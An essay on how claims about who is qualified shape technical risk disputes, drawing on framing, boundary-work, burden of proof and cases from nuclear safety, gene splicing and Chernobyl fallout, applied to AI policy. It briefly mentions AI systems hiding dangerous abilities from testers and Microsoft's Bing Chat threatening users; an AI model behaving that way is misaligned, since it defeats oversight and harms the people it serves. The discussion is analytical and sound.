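# Who counts as qualified: claims about expertise as political moves in disputes over technical risk and AI

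## What does it mean to call a claim about expertise a political move?

When people disagree in public about how dangerous a technology is, they usually end up disagreeing about who is qualified to judge. This happened with nuclear power and gene splicing, and it is happening now with artificial intelligence (AI). A technical risk dispute is a public disagreement about how likely or how bad a technology's harms are, in which some of the evidence takes special training to judge. A claim about expertise in such a dispute is an assertion that some person or group is, or is not, able to judge the matter. The claim is a political move when it affects who takes part in a collective decision or whose judgement counts in it.

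Suppose a lawyer tells a parliamentary committee that AI systems can hide dangerous abilities from the people who test them, and that companies should pay for the damage their systems do. A committee member replies, truthfully, that the lawyer is not an AI researcher.

The answer can lower the weight of her testimony. The committee cannot check for itself what AI systems hide from testers, and on that point a lawyer's unsupported claim deserves less weight than a claim from someone who runs the tests. She can still speak, and if she has cited the people who run the tests, the committee can read their work.

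It can also assign the question to a profession. The committee member implies that an AI researcher would be the right person to ask, which is doubtful for half of what she said. Who should pay for damage is a question of liability law, which she knows and most AI researchers do not, and of fairness, which is not the specialty of any profession. The label is imprecise even for the technical half, since the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that skill in building AI does not necessarily carry over to AI safety.

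The remark can also exclude her from the discussion altogether. The committee drops her from its list of witnesses, newspapers report that an unqualified person raised an alarm, and nobody answers what she said about liability. Listeners who only discounted her word on testing would still have to deal with that argument. The member who made the remark may have meant only to caution colleagues about one technical point.

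### Expertise, credentials and standing

Part of the trouble is that "qualified" can refer to expertise, credentials or standing. Expertise is the ability to judge a given kind of question, certified or not. A credential is a public sign of expertise, such as a degree, a prize, a job or a publication record. A person has standing when decision-makers treat her view as one they must hear or answer. The three usually occur together, but a person can have any one of them without the others.

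In 2011 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a proof about the smallest number of episodes a viewer must watch to see a series in every possible order, a puzzle mathematicians had studied for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sci-Fi Writer Greg Egan and Anonymous Math Whiz Advance Permutation Problem* (2018), the proof drew attention only after the novelist Greg Egan proved a related result seven years later. Two mathematicians then independently checked the anonymous proof and found it correct. One of them said this took a lot of work because the poster had not explained the key ideas clearly. The poster already had real expertise in 2011, but showed no credential, and nobody was obliged to take the proof seriously.

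A credential is easier to get without the expertise it is supposed to show. CBS News' *Degrees For Sale At Spam U* describes the case of Colby Nolan, a six-year-old black cat who belonged to a deputy attorney general in Pennsylvania. Investigators paid an online university $299 for a bachelor's degree in the cat's name and listed babysitting and retail management as his experience, and the university decided that his résumé entitled him to an MBA.

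Jessica Lange, Sissy Spacek and Jane Fonda had standing without expertise when House Democrats invited them to testify on the emotional toll of the American farm crisis. Each had played a distressed farm wife on film. The Los Angeles Times' *Actresses' Role in Farm Issue Stirs Criticism* quotes Tony Coelho, the congressman who helped arrange the session, defending them. He said they had every right to testify, which is a claim about standing. He added that they probably understood agriculture better than "the actor in the White House", meaning Ronald Reagan, which is a weak claim about expertise. A reader's letter, printed under the title *Movie Stars and Farm Policy*, asked since when playing a part had made an actress an expert on agricultural crises.

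The lawyer before the committee lacks one credential, but she lacks expertise for only one of her two statements. Whether she should have standing may depend on something else, such as whether the companies' systems have harmed her clients.

### Framing and boundary-work

The communication scholar Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience, to promote a particular view of the matter. People can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In the cold war frame of American foreign news, a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were its cause, their atheistic aggression was the moral wrong, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

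One sentence can do several of these jobs. "She is not an AI researcher" focuses only on the lawyer's occupation. It suggests that the problem is unqualified people alarming the public, and that the remedy is for the committee to ask the researchers. Someone who hears only that sentence won't learn that she spoke about liability, and Entman thinks such omissions can guide an audience as much as what the speaker includes.

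He illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were described as saving 200 people for certain or a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, only 22% chose the certain option. Both descriptions were accurate, but the first emphasised the people who would be saved and the second emphasised those who would die.

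Frames can also keep a position out of a debate. Entman writes that before the 1991 war with Iraq, American political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and the news presented only two remedies, war now or sanctions with war probably later. Journalists did not consider other views newsworthy. Without publicity, those views won few supporters, so the elites felt no pressure to consider them. Entman cautions, though, that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers, who bring their own beliefs. For example, a listener who distrusts AI companies might trust a speaker more after hearing that "she is not an AI researcher."

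Boundary-work, a more specialised idea, is the sociologist Gieryn's term for what scientists do when they present science to the public and politicians as having selected characteristics that place some other activity outside it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he noted that people separate science from non-science every day, even though scholars had failed to agree on what distinguishes them. School administrators, for example, put chemistry on the curriculum and leave alchemy off it. He therefore studied the distinction as a practical problem for scientists.

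He describes three occasions for it. When scientists want to extend their authority over ground that another profession holds, they sharpen the contrast with that rival, as the physicist John Tyndall did against the clergy in Victorian England. When they want a monopoly, they cast rivals within the field as outsiders, with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur". When they want to protect their autonomy, they blame bad consequences on people elsewhere. The example of this is a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, written when the Reagan administration wanted tighter controls on scientific communication for fear of helping the Soviet military. The panel answered that university research was basic science, that the damaging leaks came mostly from equipment sales, espionage and the like, and that the government should leave the universities alone.

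The fight for a monopoly is clearest in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, each responsible for a mental faculty and larger when that faculty is stronger. They claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. George Combe, their most vocal advocate in the city, was popularly regarded as a scientist until about 1820, and Edinburgh's anatomists and their allies set about ending that reputation. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's belief that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton challenged him to name a single practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe said the experts could not judge fairly because they had already declared their contempt,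 and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. Hamilton saw no use in putting the matter to a public he considered ignorant.

By this point the anatomists and phrenologists were arguing as much about who could judge as about brains. The anatomists won. Combe failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Scientists absorbed some of phrenology's ideas into physiological psychology but excluded Combe.

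### Function, truth and intent

Gieryn also sets out what the anatomists stood to lose: reputations and posts, the authority of experts over popular opinion, and peace with the Church, which phrenology endangered by tracing religious feeling to the size of an organ of "veneration". But they also had good grounds for rejecting phrenology, because the bumps on a skull don't indicate character, and Combe did evade the test that went against him. The anatomists were therefore not suppressing a respectable science to protect their interests.

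In *The Social Construction of What?*, the philosopher Hacking (1999) borrows a distinction that the sociologist Karl Mannheim drew in 1925 between "denying the truth" of an idea and "determining the function" it serves. Mannheim called the second activity unmasking, and it can strip an idea of its authority without refuting it. Hacking gives the example of common beliefs about serial killers, such as that they are rare, that most are men and that they had vile childhoods. These beliefs are mostly true, but one can still show, as Hacking expects Philip Jenkins's 1994 book on the subject to do, that the category serves parts of law enforcement and has created a new kind of expert. Hacking also describes a businesswoman in Toronto who would not let couriers into her fourth-floor office for fear of serial killers. A friend could tell her that serial killers do not invade premises like hers,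 which bears directly on whether she is in danger. The friend could also say that somebody had conned her into a fear that served other people's interests, but that would not directly address the danger.

A claim can also serve a political function when the speaker is honest. Tyndall described science as practical and empirical when he argued against the clergy, and as theoretical and pure when he argued against engineers. Each description suited the occasion, but science is all of these things, and Gieryn writes that no one can accuse Tyndall of "bad faith". In *How Propaganda Works*, the philosopher Stanley (2015) argues that even propaganda can be true and sincere. He imagines a non-Muslim American politician who announces that there are Muslims among us. The statement is true, and the politician makes it to spread fear. Propaganda is too strong a word for most remarks about people's qualifications,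 but with those remarks, too, we can't tell what they are for just from whether they are accurate.

Stanley also gives an example about expertise, from a 1975 report on the governability of democracies. In it, the political scientist Samuel Huntington complained of "an excess of democracy" in the United States and looked to claims of expertise and experience to "override the claims of democracy as a way of constituting authority". Stanley reads this as advice to make citizens feel unqualified to decide matters that are properly theirs. He warns that such uses of expertise breed distrust of scientists, even when the scientists are right about vaccines or the climate. That warning holds whatever Huntington meant, but Stanley's reading is harsher than the quoted words require, since someone can think expertise should sometimes outrank a vote without wanting to intimidate citizens.

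Almost every remark in a dispute helps somebody, so if that is enough to make a remark political, the word tells us almost nothing. It is useful only alongside other questions: whether the remark is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it is relevant to the point at issue. The lawyer is not an AI researcher, and the committee member who said so presumably believes it. That fact is relevant to the lawyer's statement about testing but hardly at all to her statement about who should pay. If she is not heard on either subject because of the remark, it has had more effect than its relevance justifies, though it is still true. A colleague who objects that the remark is "just politics" may get her back on the witness list, but has given the committee no reason to think that AI systems hide anything from their testers. A speaker's interests can affect how far to trust testimony that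 listeners cannot check, but that is a question of reliability and needs its own rules.

### The parties to the AI debate

People who argue about AI do not all want to settle the same question, and some belong to more than one of the groups below.

Company leaders care most about how fast they are allowed to build and under what rules. By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were backing calls to slow AI down. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that their reasons may be self-serving, but add that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

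AI safety researchers work mainly on loss of control and catastrophe, including existential risk. Existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Many in this community want a decision on whether anyone may build such systems and what proof of safety they would need.

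AI ethics researchers study present harms such as bias, labour abuses and surveillance, and want to establish who is responsible for them. The border between the two communities is disputed. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), work on bias and privacy clearly belongs to AI safety if the term means preventing harm from AI, yet people often treat that work as marginal to the field or outside it. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) welcomed meetings between the two communities, though one remarked that "the safety groups have money and presence".

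Sceptics of AI risk doubt the catastrophic scenarios and want attention and regulation to go elsewhere, but they disagree about the value of industry experience. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that such experience makes people less reliable commentators, and in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed. In the headline of Lehmann's (2026) interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, the sceptical case rests on a veteran's authority. ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity.) Both writers' pieces promise to turn to the "real" problems or risks, and UW News' *Q&A* (2026) uses the same word to introduce five University of Washington researchers. The word is a small piece of framing, because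 the parties disagree about which risks are real.

Officials have to decide which rules to write, who will enforce them and whose advice to take in the meantime. Some campaigners want to stop the most advanced systems outright, while others want action on jobs, surveillance or data centres. The public will live with the results but has no single demand. Others often cite surveys to speak for it, but the wording of the questions affects the answers. Entman cites research on AIDS in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

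## How can a dispute over qualifications change what gets decided?

A dispute over who is qualified to judge a technology can change a decision about it without changing anyone's mind about the danger. It can change which question decision-makers ask, who takes part, whose opinions count, who has to prove what, and whether anyone answers a given argument.

### Calling the question technical or political

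The physicist Weinberg argued in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) that science cannot answer many questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language. He called these questions trans-scientific, and argued that they don't fit the division of roles officials often assume, in which scientists say what a technology will do and politicians say whether the country wants it.

One of his examples is low-level radiation. Experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that standard-setters had accepted for groups of the public, would raise the rate by 0.5%. An experimenter would need about eight billion mice to detect so small an increase with 95% confidence.

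Another is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers list the chains of failures that could lead to one and calculate the total probability from the known failure rates of the parts. They might arrive at one in ten million per reactor per year. To check that directly, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to expect a single accident. The engineers also can't prove that they have thought of every way a reactor might fail.

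Weinberg also counted some value judgements as trans-scientific, such as which branch of science deserves more money. A letter to the journal Minerva, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. Calling an open question unanswerable may discourage the research that would answer it.

How a question is classified affects who decides it. Weinberg wanted scientists to settle scientific questions among themselves, with formal hearings and cross-examination for trans-scientific questions and politics for questions of value. In the dispute over supersonic airliners, he thought experts could settle whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The effect of the exhaust on the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific, so hearings might help. Whether to build the aircraft was a political choice.

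The parties fight over the label because so much depends on it. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) describes American disputes over carcinogens in which scientists, officials and interest groups all drew the line between science and policy to suit themselves. This is boundary-work between science and government, and "trans-science" was one of the contested terms. Jasanoff's 1990 book *The Fifth Branch* introduced the idea of regulatory science, meaning science produced to support official decisions. According to her summary in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, the book argues that nobody can find the boundary between science and policy in advance, because advisers and agencies create it as they work.

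Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, contrasts regulatory science with ordinary research. Researchers look for original results, have no fixed deadline and answer to their peers. Regulatory scientists look for results that bear on a policy, often in unpublished studies, work to legal timetables, and answer to Congress, the courts and the media. They also have fewer agreed standards for judging a study, and more people have a reason to contest it.

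In two of her cases, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took opposite positions on whether its official advisers could discuss the meaning of "adverse health effect". In the late 1970s, the advisers criticised the science behind the agency's proposed limit on ozone in the air. The EPA turned to a more sympathetic committee and argued that the definition was policy, which the official advisers had no right to review. The agency was sued and drew a good deal of criticism. In a later review, it let its advisers discuss the definition and won their support, though by then it had also improved its methods.

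The decision about Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth, was treated as a scientific question. EPA staff concluded that Alar posed a significant cancer risk and should come off the market promptly. A scientific panel judged the animal studies too flawed for calculating the risk, and the agency felt it could only ask the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for more tests. The panel was qualified to judge the studies, but its verdict also in effect decided that Alar would stay on sale during the new tests, which was a choice about how much risk to accept. Uniroyal's tests then apparently confirmed the earlier findings.

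An agency or a company gains from calling a question technical when it expects the experts to agree with it, and from calling it political when it doesn't. An opponent can respond by asking which part of the question an experiment could settle and who should decide the rest. Dividing the question this way also helps in disputes about AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), because there are no past data to calibrate an estimate. If they are right, the question is trans-scientific, meaning that it can be stated in scientific terms but science can't answer it. That wouldn't show that the probability is low, or that computer scientists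 should decide what to do about it.

### Widening or narrowing the circle

The political scientist Schattschneider (1957) argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* that the outcome of a conflict depends heavily on its scope, meaning who and how many take part. If Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry joins in, the fight changes "no matter what Harry does". Someone who knows the balance of forces can therefore fix the result in advance by keeping the number of participants small enough. Appeals to privacy, free enterprise and local control tend to keep people out, while appeals to equality and justice tend to bring them in. Schattschneider did not list appeals to expertise, but telling people to leave a decision to those who understand it also keeps people out.

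The side that is winning a dispute within a small group wants to keep others out of it, while the losing side wants to involve a wider audience. Environmental groups lost the argument over Alar before the scientific panel, and a court rejected their case on procedural grounds. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then drew national attention with its own assessment of the risk, which relied partly on studies that the panel had discredited. Consumers pressured Uniroyal, which withdrew the product. The panel's opinion of those studies mattered much less to consumers than it had in the technical review.

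Including the public in a technical debate can make the decision better or worse. Weinberg noted that Soviet pressurised water reactors had until recently lacked containment shells because Soviet engineers thought the accident that shells guard against was not credible. American reactors had shells and many layers of safety systems. He thought the American emphasis on safety was an advantage and gave public debate some of the credit, though he admitted that an influential safety committee might also explain it. But he also complained that once the public discusses remote accidents, they seem more plausible than specialists meant.

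People whom others want to exclude can respond by showing what they would add. In another of Jasanoff's cases, an expert panel advised the US Food and Drug Administration on sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe reactions in some people. The panel first proposed warning labels in a draft. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and other scientists, it still found sulfites safe for most people but decided that labels would not protect those who were sensitive. It recommended banning sulfites from some foods, including fresh produce on salad bars, and the resulting partial ban met no serious opposition. The experts could hear from people who knew where sulfites were used and still judge the medical evidence themselves.

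### Choosing the field whose members count

A decision-maker can also leave the circle as it is and count only some of the opinions in it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 informed people have a view on whether governments should require safety testing of advanced AI. Of these, 600 build AI models, and 40% of them are in favour. Another 100 study AI safety, and 90% of them are in favour. The other 300 are lawyers and social scientists, and 60% of them are in favour.

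| Whose opinions count (invented numbers) | People | In favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 510 | 51% |
| Builders only | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Builders and safety researchers | 700 | 330 | 47% |
| Safety researchers, lawyers and social scientists | 400 | 270 | 67.5% |

An official who counts everyone can report a narrow majority for testing. If she counts only the builders, on the ground that they know the systems best, she can report that most experts are against it. Adding the safety researchers still leaves a majority against. If she leaves out the builders because they have a stake in the matter, two-thirds of the experts are in favour. These results differ even though nobody has changed their mind. Giving the three groups equal weight doesn't avoid this choice. It yields 63% in favour, but only because each safety researcher then counts six times as much as each builder.

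The example works because the groups differ in both size and opinion, as real fields often do. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Employers mattered too: whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those at private laboratories, consultancies and federal organisations. (Surveys of AI experts also have to choose whom to include.)

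Such differences can come from the purposes of each field rather than from bias or ignorance. *Which Science?* (Biber 2012) describes a dispute over whether the world's fisheries were collapsing. The marine ecologist Boris Worm relied on records of how much fish commercial crews caught for a given effort. These records go back decades and cover much of the world, but catches can fall for reasons other than a shortage of fish. Fisheries scientists preferred detailed assessments of particular stocks, which are more accurate but cover few stocks and few years. Biber traces the dispute to what each field is for. Ecologists wanted a picture of the whole ocean. Fisheries scientists advise on harvests, so they also worry about estimates that are too low, which lead people to go without fish they could safely have caught.

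Some fields are still better than others at answering a particular question. Biber also cites a study in which more than a quarter of American meteorologists called climate change a "scam", while a survey of climatologists found that 90% believed it was real. Meteorologists forecast the weather over days or months, so the climatologists' view deserves more weight on a change that takes a century.

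Whoever lists the relevant fields gains most, and lawmakers can choose those fields to serve a purpose. Conservation biologists treat protecting species as an essential goal, so a law that relies on their advice builds in that goal. Biber thinks this can help protect a policy from later pressure by special interests, and suggests mixing disciplines when lawmakers are unsure what they want. Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, also recommend including several disciplines. They found that every industry scientist in their study, but no ecologist, shared one outlook on genetically modified (GM) crops.

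An opponent can ask for the count under several definitions of the field, then ask what people in those fields disagree about. If the builders in the invented example oppose mandatory testing because the tests miss dangerous abilities, safety researchers can check that claim. But the builders' skill at making models gives their preference no extra weight if they object because delay is expensive.

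### Shifting the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the lawyer before the parliamentary committee says that AI systems can hide dangerous abilities from testers, and a company researcher says that they can't. If the committee demands proof from her but accepts his word because of his job, she loses whenever the evidence is unclear. His experience may be a reason to believe him, but he has made a factual claim, and the committee could ask what tests he ran.

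Politicians can place the same burden on anyone who wants a new rule. Casper and colleagues cite a letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, SB 1047, and said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard can stop anyone from collecting it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Requiring such reports would produce evidence, so it makes little sense to wait for evidence before requiring them.

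How much proof to ask for should depend on what the proposed action costs. On a simple calculation with invented figures, a $1 million reporting rule that would prevent a $100 million accident is worth having if the chance of the accident is above 1%. A $50 million ban that would prevent the same accident is worth having only if the chance is above 50%. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise asked for a high standard of proof only where a policy is "highly committal", which is more defensible than asking for it everywhere.

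A heavy burden of proof helps whoever is content with things as they are, and it might help companies most, since they hold the data. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on possible American AI rules. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. So companies were not overwhelming regulators with citations, at least in public comments. But the study counted sources without measuring their influence, and it left out more than 10,000 short submissions, mostly from individuals, who may have had experience to report but nothing to cite.

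Opponents of a technology can also use the burden of proof. If a law forbids the release of an AI system until its developer proves it harmless, the developer loses whenever the evidence is unclear. Weinberg pointed out that no finite experiment can prove anything totally harmless, so a demand for complete proof of safety amounts to a ban. The side that carries the burden can ask what happens if nobody proves anything, and why that should be the default.

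### Arguing about motives

In 2001 the ecologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported that genes from GM maize had got into native varieties in Mexico, which had banned the GM crop. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) describes how the argument quickly turned to motives. Defenders of Quist and Chapela said the critics were serving the biotechnology industry, and the critics' side called the two ecologists shills for the industry's opponents.

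Quist and Chapela claimed both that the genes were present and that they had inserted themselves at several unpredictable places in the maize genome. Allison Snow, who studies how genes spread between plants, thought the evidence for the second claim was poor but the first was well supported, and noted that the Mexican government had confirmed it. Wayne Parrott, a crop geneticist, dismissed the whole paper because it relied on a preliminary test without a more reliable follow-up. Knowing who paid these scientists would not show whether the genes were there.

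Sarewitz goes further and calls a scientist's discipline a kind of unavoidable conflict of interest. The comparison is useful up to a point, since the geneticists did care most about control over single plants and the ecologists about surprises in whole ecosystems. But a geneticist can't give up her training the way she could sell shares in a seed company, and her training is also the reason to consult her.

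People on all sides make accusations about motive. Jasanoff (2021), in *Back from the Brink*, writes that from the late 1970s American industries continually accused federal agencies and their advisers of letting politics contaminate science. In the Alar dispute, environmentalists suspected the advisers of siding with industry. Casper and colleagues point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. Readers deserved to know about those ties before trusting the authors' judgement, but the ties do not show that drastic policies should need less evidence.

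Arguing about motives helps people who want to avoid discussing the evidence or who gain from delay. Someone accused of having a stake in the outcome can disclose it, then restate her argument with data others can check, so that it no longer depends on trusting her. If she only insists that she is honest, the discussion stays on her character instead of the evidence.

### When lacking credentials becomes the qualification

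Populists, who claim to speak for ordinary people against an elite, can treat credentials as a reason for distrust. They argue that training marks someone as a member of the elite, and that people without credentials are more trustworthy because no institution has shaped or paid them. George Combe, the Edinburgh phrenologist, came close to an early version of this argument when he told his audiences to ignore the hostile anatomists and observe nature for themselves.

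Weinberg's example is Immanuel Velikovsky, whose book *Worlds in Collision* (1950) claimed that planets had nearly collided with the Earth in ancient times. Scientists refused to take him seriously because he ignored the rules by which they test one another's work. Weinberg thought much of the public saw him as another Galileo, "the victim of an arrogant elite". People who see a dispute that way no longer count expert criticism against the outsider, however many experts agree, because they attribute it to arrogance or to experts protecting each other. In the invented example, a populist could dismiss all 1,000 informed people at once.

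The outsider gains an audience, and a politician who sides with him no longer has to answer the experts. But the complaint is often partly true. Weinberg quotes the political theorist Harold Laski, who wrote in 1930 that experts have a "caste-spirit" and tend to neglect evidence from outside their own ranks. He also cites the saying that the person whose shoe pinches can tell the shoemaker something, though knowing where a shoe hurts doesn't mean the wearer can make one.

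An expert who answers by listing her degrees confirms the populist's view of her. She does better to acknowledge what the outsider knows, such as how a technology has affected his work, and to explain the factual evidence so that his audience can follow it. Scientists may find this a poor use of their time when the theory is as bad as Velikovsky's. Weinberg thought they now had to do it anyway, because science had come to depend on public money, and losing public support could destroy it more surely than public meddling could.

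## What do earlier disputes over nuclear power, gene splicing, fallout and AIDS show?

Immanuel Velikovsky was wrong about the planets, but other people without the usual credentials have been right about a technical risk when official experts were wrong. Some scientists with excellent credentials have also been wrong, and in South Africa their claims helped the government justify withholding medicine from people dying of AIDS. Five disputes from the late twentieth century are old enough for historians to check much of what each side claimed.

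### The reactor safety study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely reactor accidents were. It wanted the results for its advice to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979) notes that the study's leader, Norman Rasmussen, was chairman of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975, published his final report in October of that year as WASH-1400.

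Rasmussen's team used the method Weinberg had described, tracing possible chains of failures. The NRC announced the results with great confidence in a press release. It put the chance that someone living near a nuclear plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. It also claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

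Some of the study's doubters worked for the government. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission records, EPA staff feared that people would misuse the study, and staff at the Department of the Interior thought it neglected groundwater and earthquake conditions at reactor sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) also challenged the study. These critics were outside the NRC but belonged to the scientific community, since scientists and students at Rasmussen's own university had founded the group.

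The critics got a second hearing because Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. In 1977 the commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its other members came from universities, national laboratories, the EPA and the power companies' research institute.

Hendrie (1979), by then the NRC's chairman, reported the reviewers' findings to Congress. They found that the executive summary described the report poorly and made reactors look safer, compared with other risks, than the report justified. They also found that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticism of the draft. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they thought the stated margins of error were much too narrow.

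One reason was that the team could not put numbers on common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several parts at once. Suppose a reactor has a pump and a backup, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million times. But if a fire disables both once in 10,000 times, the chance of losing both is about 100 times higher. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a cable fire that disabled several safety systems.

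In January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis group's review. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable, and told its staff not to base decisions mainly on the study's probabilities. But the NRC kept the study's method and wanted to use it more widely, because the Lewis group had called it the best available tool wherever the data were good enough.

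The public got a simplified account of the decision. The headline of Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) was much broader than what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had decided, and the NRC told a correspondent that it "has not withdrawn support of WASH-1400". Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident was some evidence that serious failures were likelier than Rasmussen had calculated, but it killed nobody at the time, and the most quoted figures were about deaths. The critics had been right that the NRC was overconfident, but that alone did not make them right about how dangerous reactors were, a question the Lewis group had left open.

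### Gene splicing in Cambridge

The dispute over gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, began with a warning from the scientists doing it. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, to draw up guidelines. In February 1975 scientists from many countries met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions that matched the risk.

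Few scientists have restricted their own work so openly. But the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, and nearly everyone who had a say was a scientist. The argument continued after the meeting, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976) still listed three schools of thought.

The NIH published its guidelines in June 1976, grading laboratories from P1 to P4, with P4 the most secure. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council held two public hearings before overflowing audiences. The council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, which came from a radical scientists' group that was a party to the dispute. The council also created a review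 board of citizens.

Cramer reported in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* that the city manager gave the board two months to make a recommendation. Its members included an infectious disease physician, a public health nurse, a former city councillor, a structural engineer and a nun who worked in a hospital. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They spent the following months questioning scientists on both sides.

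In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additional safeguards. The city's new rules required safety training for laboratory workers and seats for laboratory technicians' representatives on the committees that oversaw the work. The Harvard Crimson reported that Alfred Vellucci, the mayor and a fierce critic of the Harvard laboratory, thanked the board and hoped that "the Nobel committee won't overlook Cambridge". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who usually opposed Vellucci, thought the spirit of the report was good.

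The epidemics that some people feared did not happen. By December 1977 the NIH was already considering whether to relax its guidelines, at a meeting described in *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977). So the scientists at Asilomar were right that most of the work could continue, and if anything they were too cautious. The Cambridge board agreed with them on the main question and added protection for technicians, who would be the first to fall ill if something escaped. Scientists who had predicted that ordinary citizens would panic or fail to follow the biology were wrong, at least about this board. The board's review delayed some experiments by several months.

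### Sheep and fallout in Cumbria

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. Government scientists first said the caesium would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks, but the last restrictions ended 26 years later.

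The three-week forecast came from a sensible calculation with one false assumption. Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that officials had found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) Lambs lose about half of their caesium every 12 days, so a lamb that took in no more would fall below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 becquerels per kilogram in three. The scientists expected the soil to lock up the caesium, as the lowland clays they had studied do. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the caesium stayed mobile, so grass took it up and the sheep that ate the grass continued to be contaminated.

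The farmers did not know about the chemistry of caesium in peat. The sociologist Wynne, who interviewed them, reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that some ecologists claimed to have known about it and to have warned the government. The government took its advice mainly from people trained in physics. On this point officials seem to have ignored scientists from another field as well as people without credentials.

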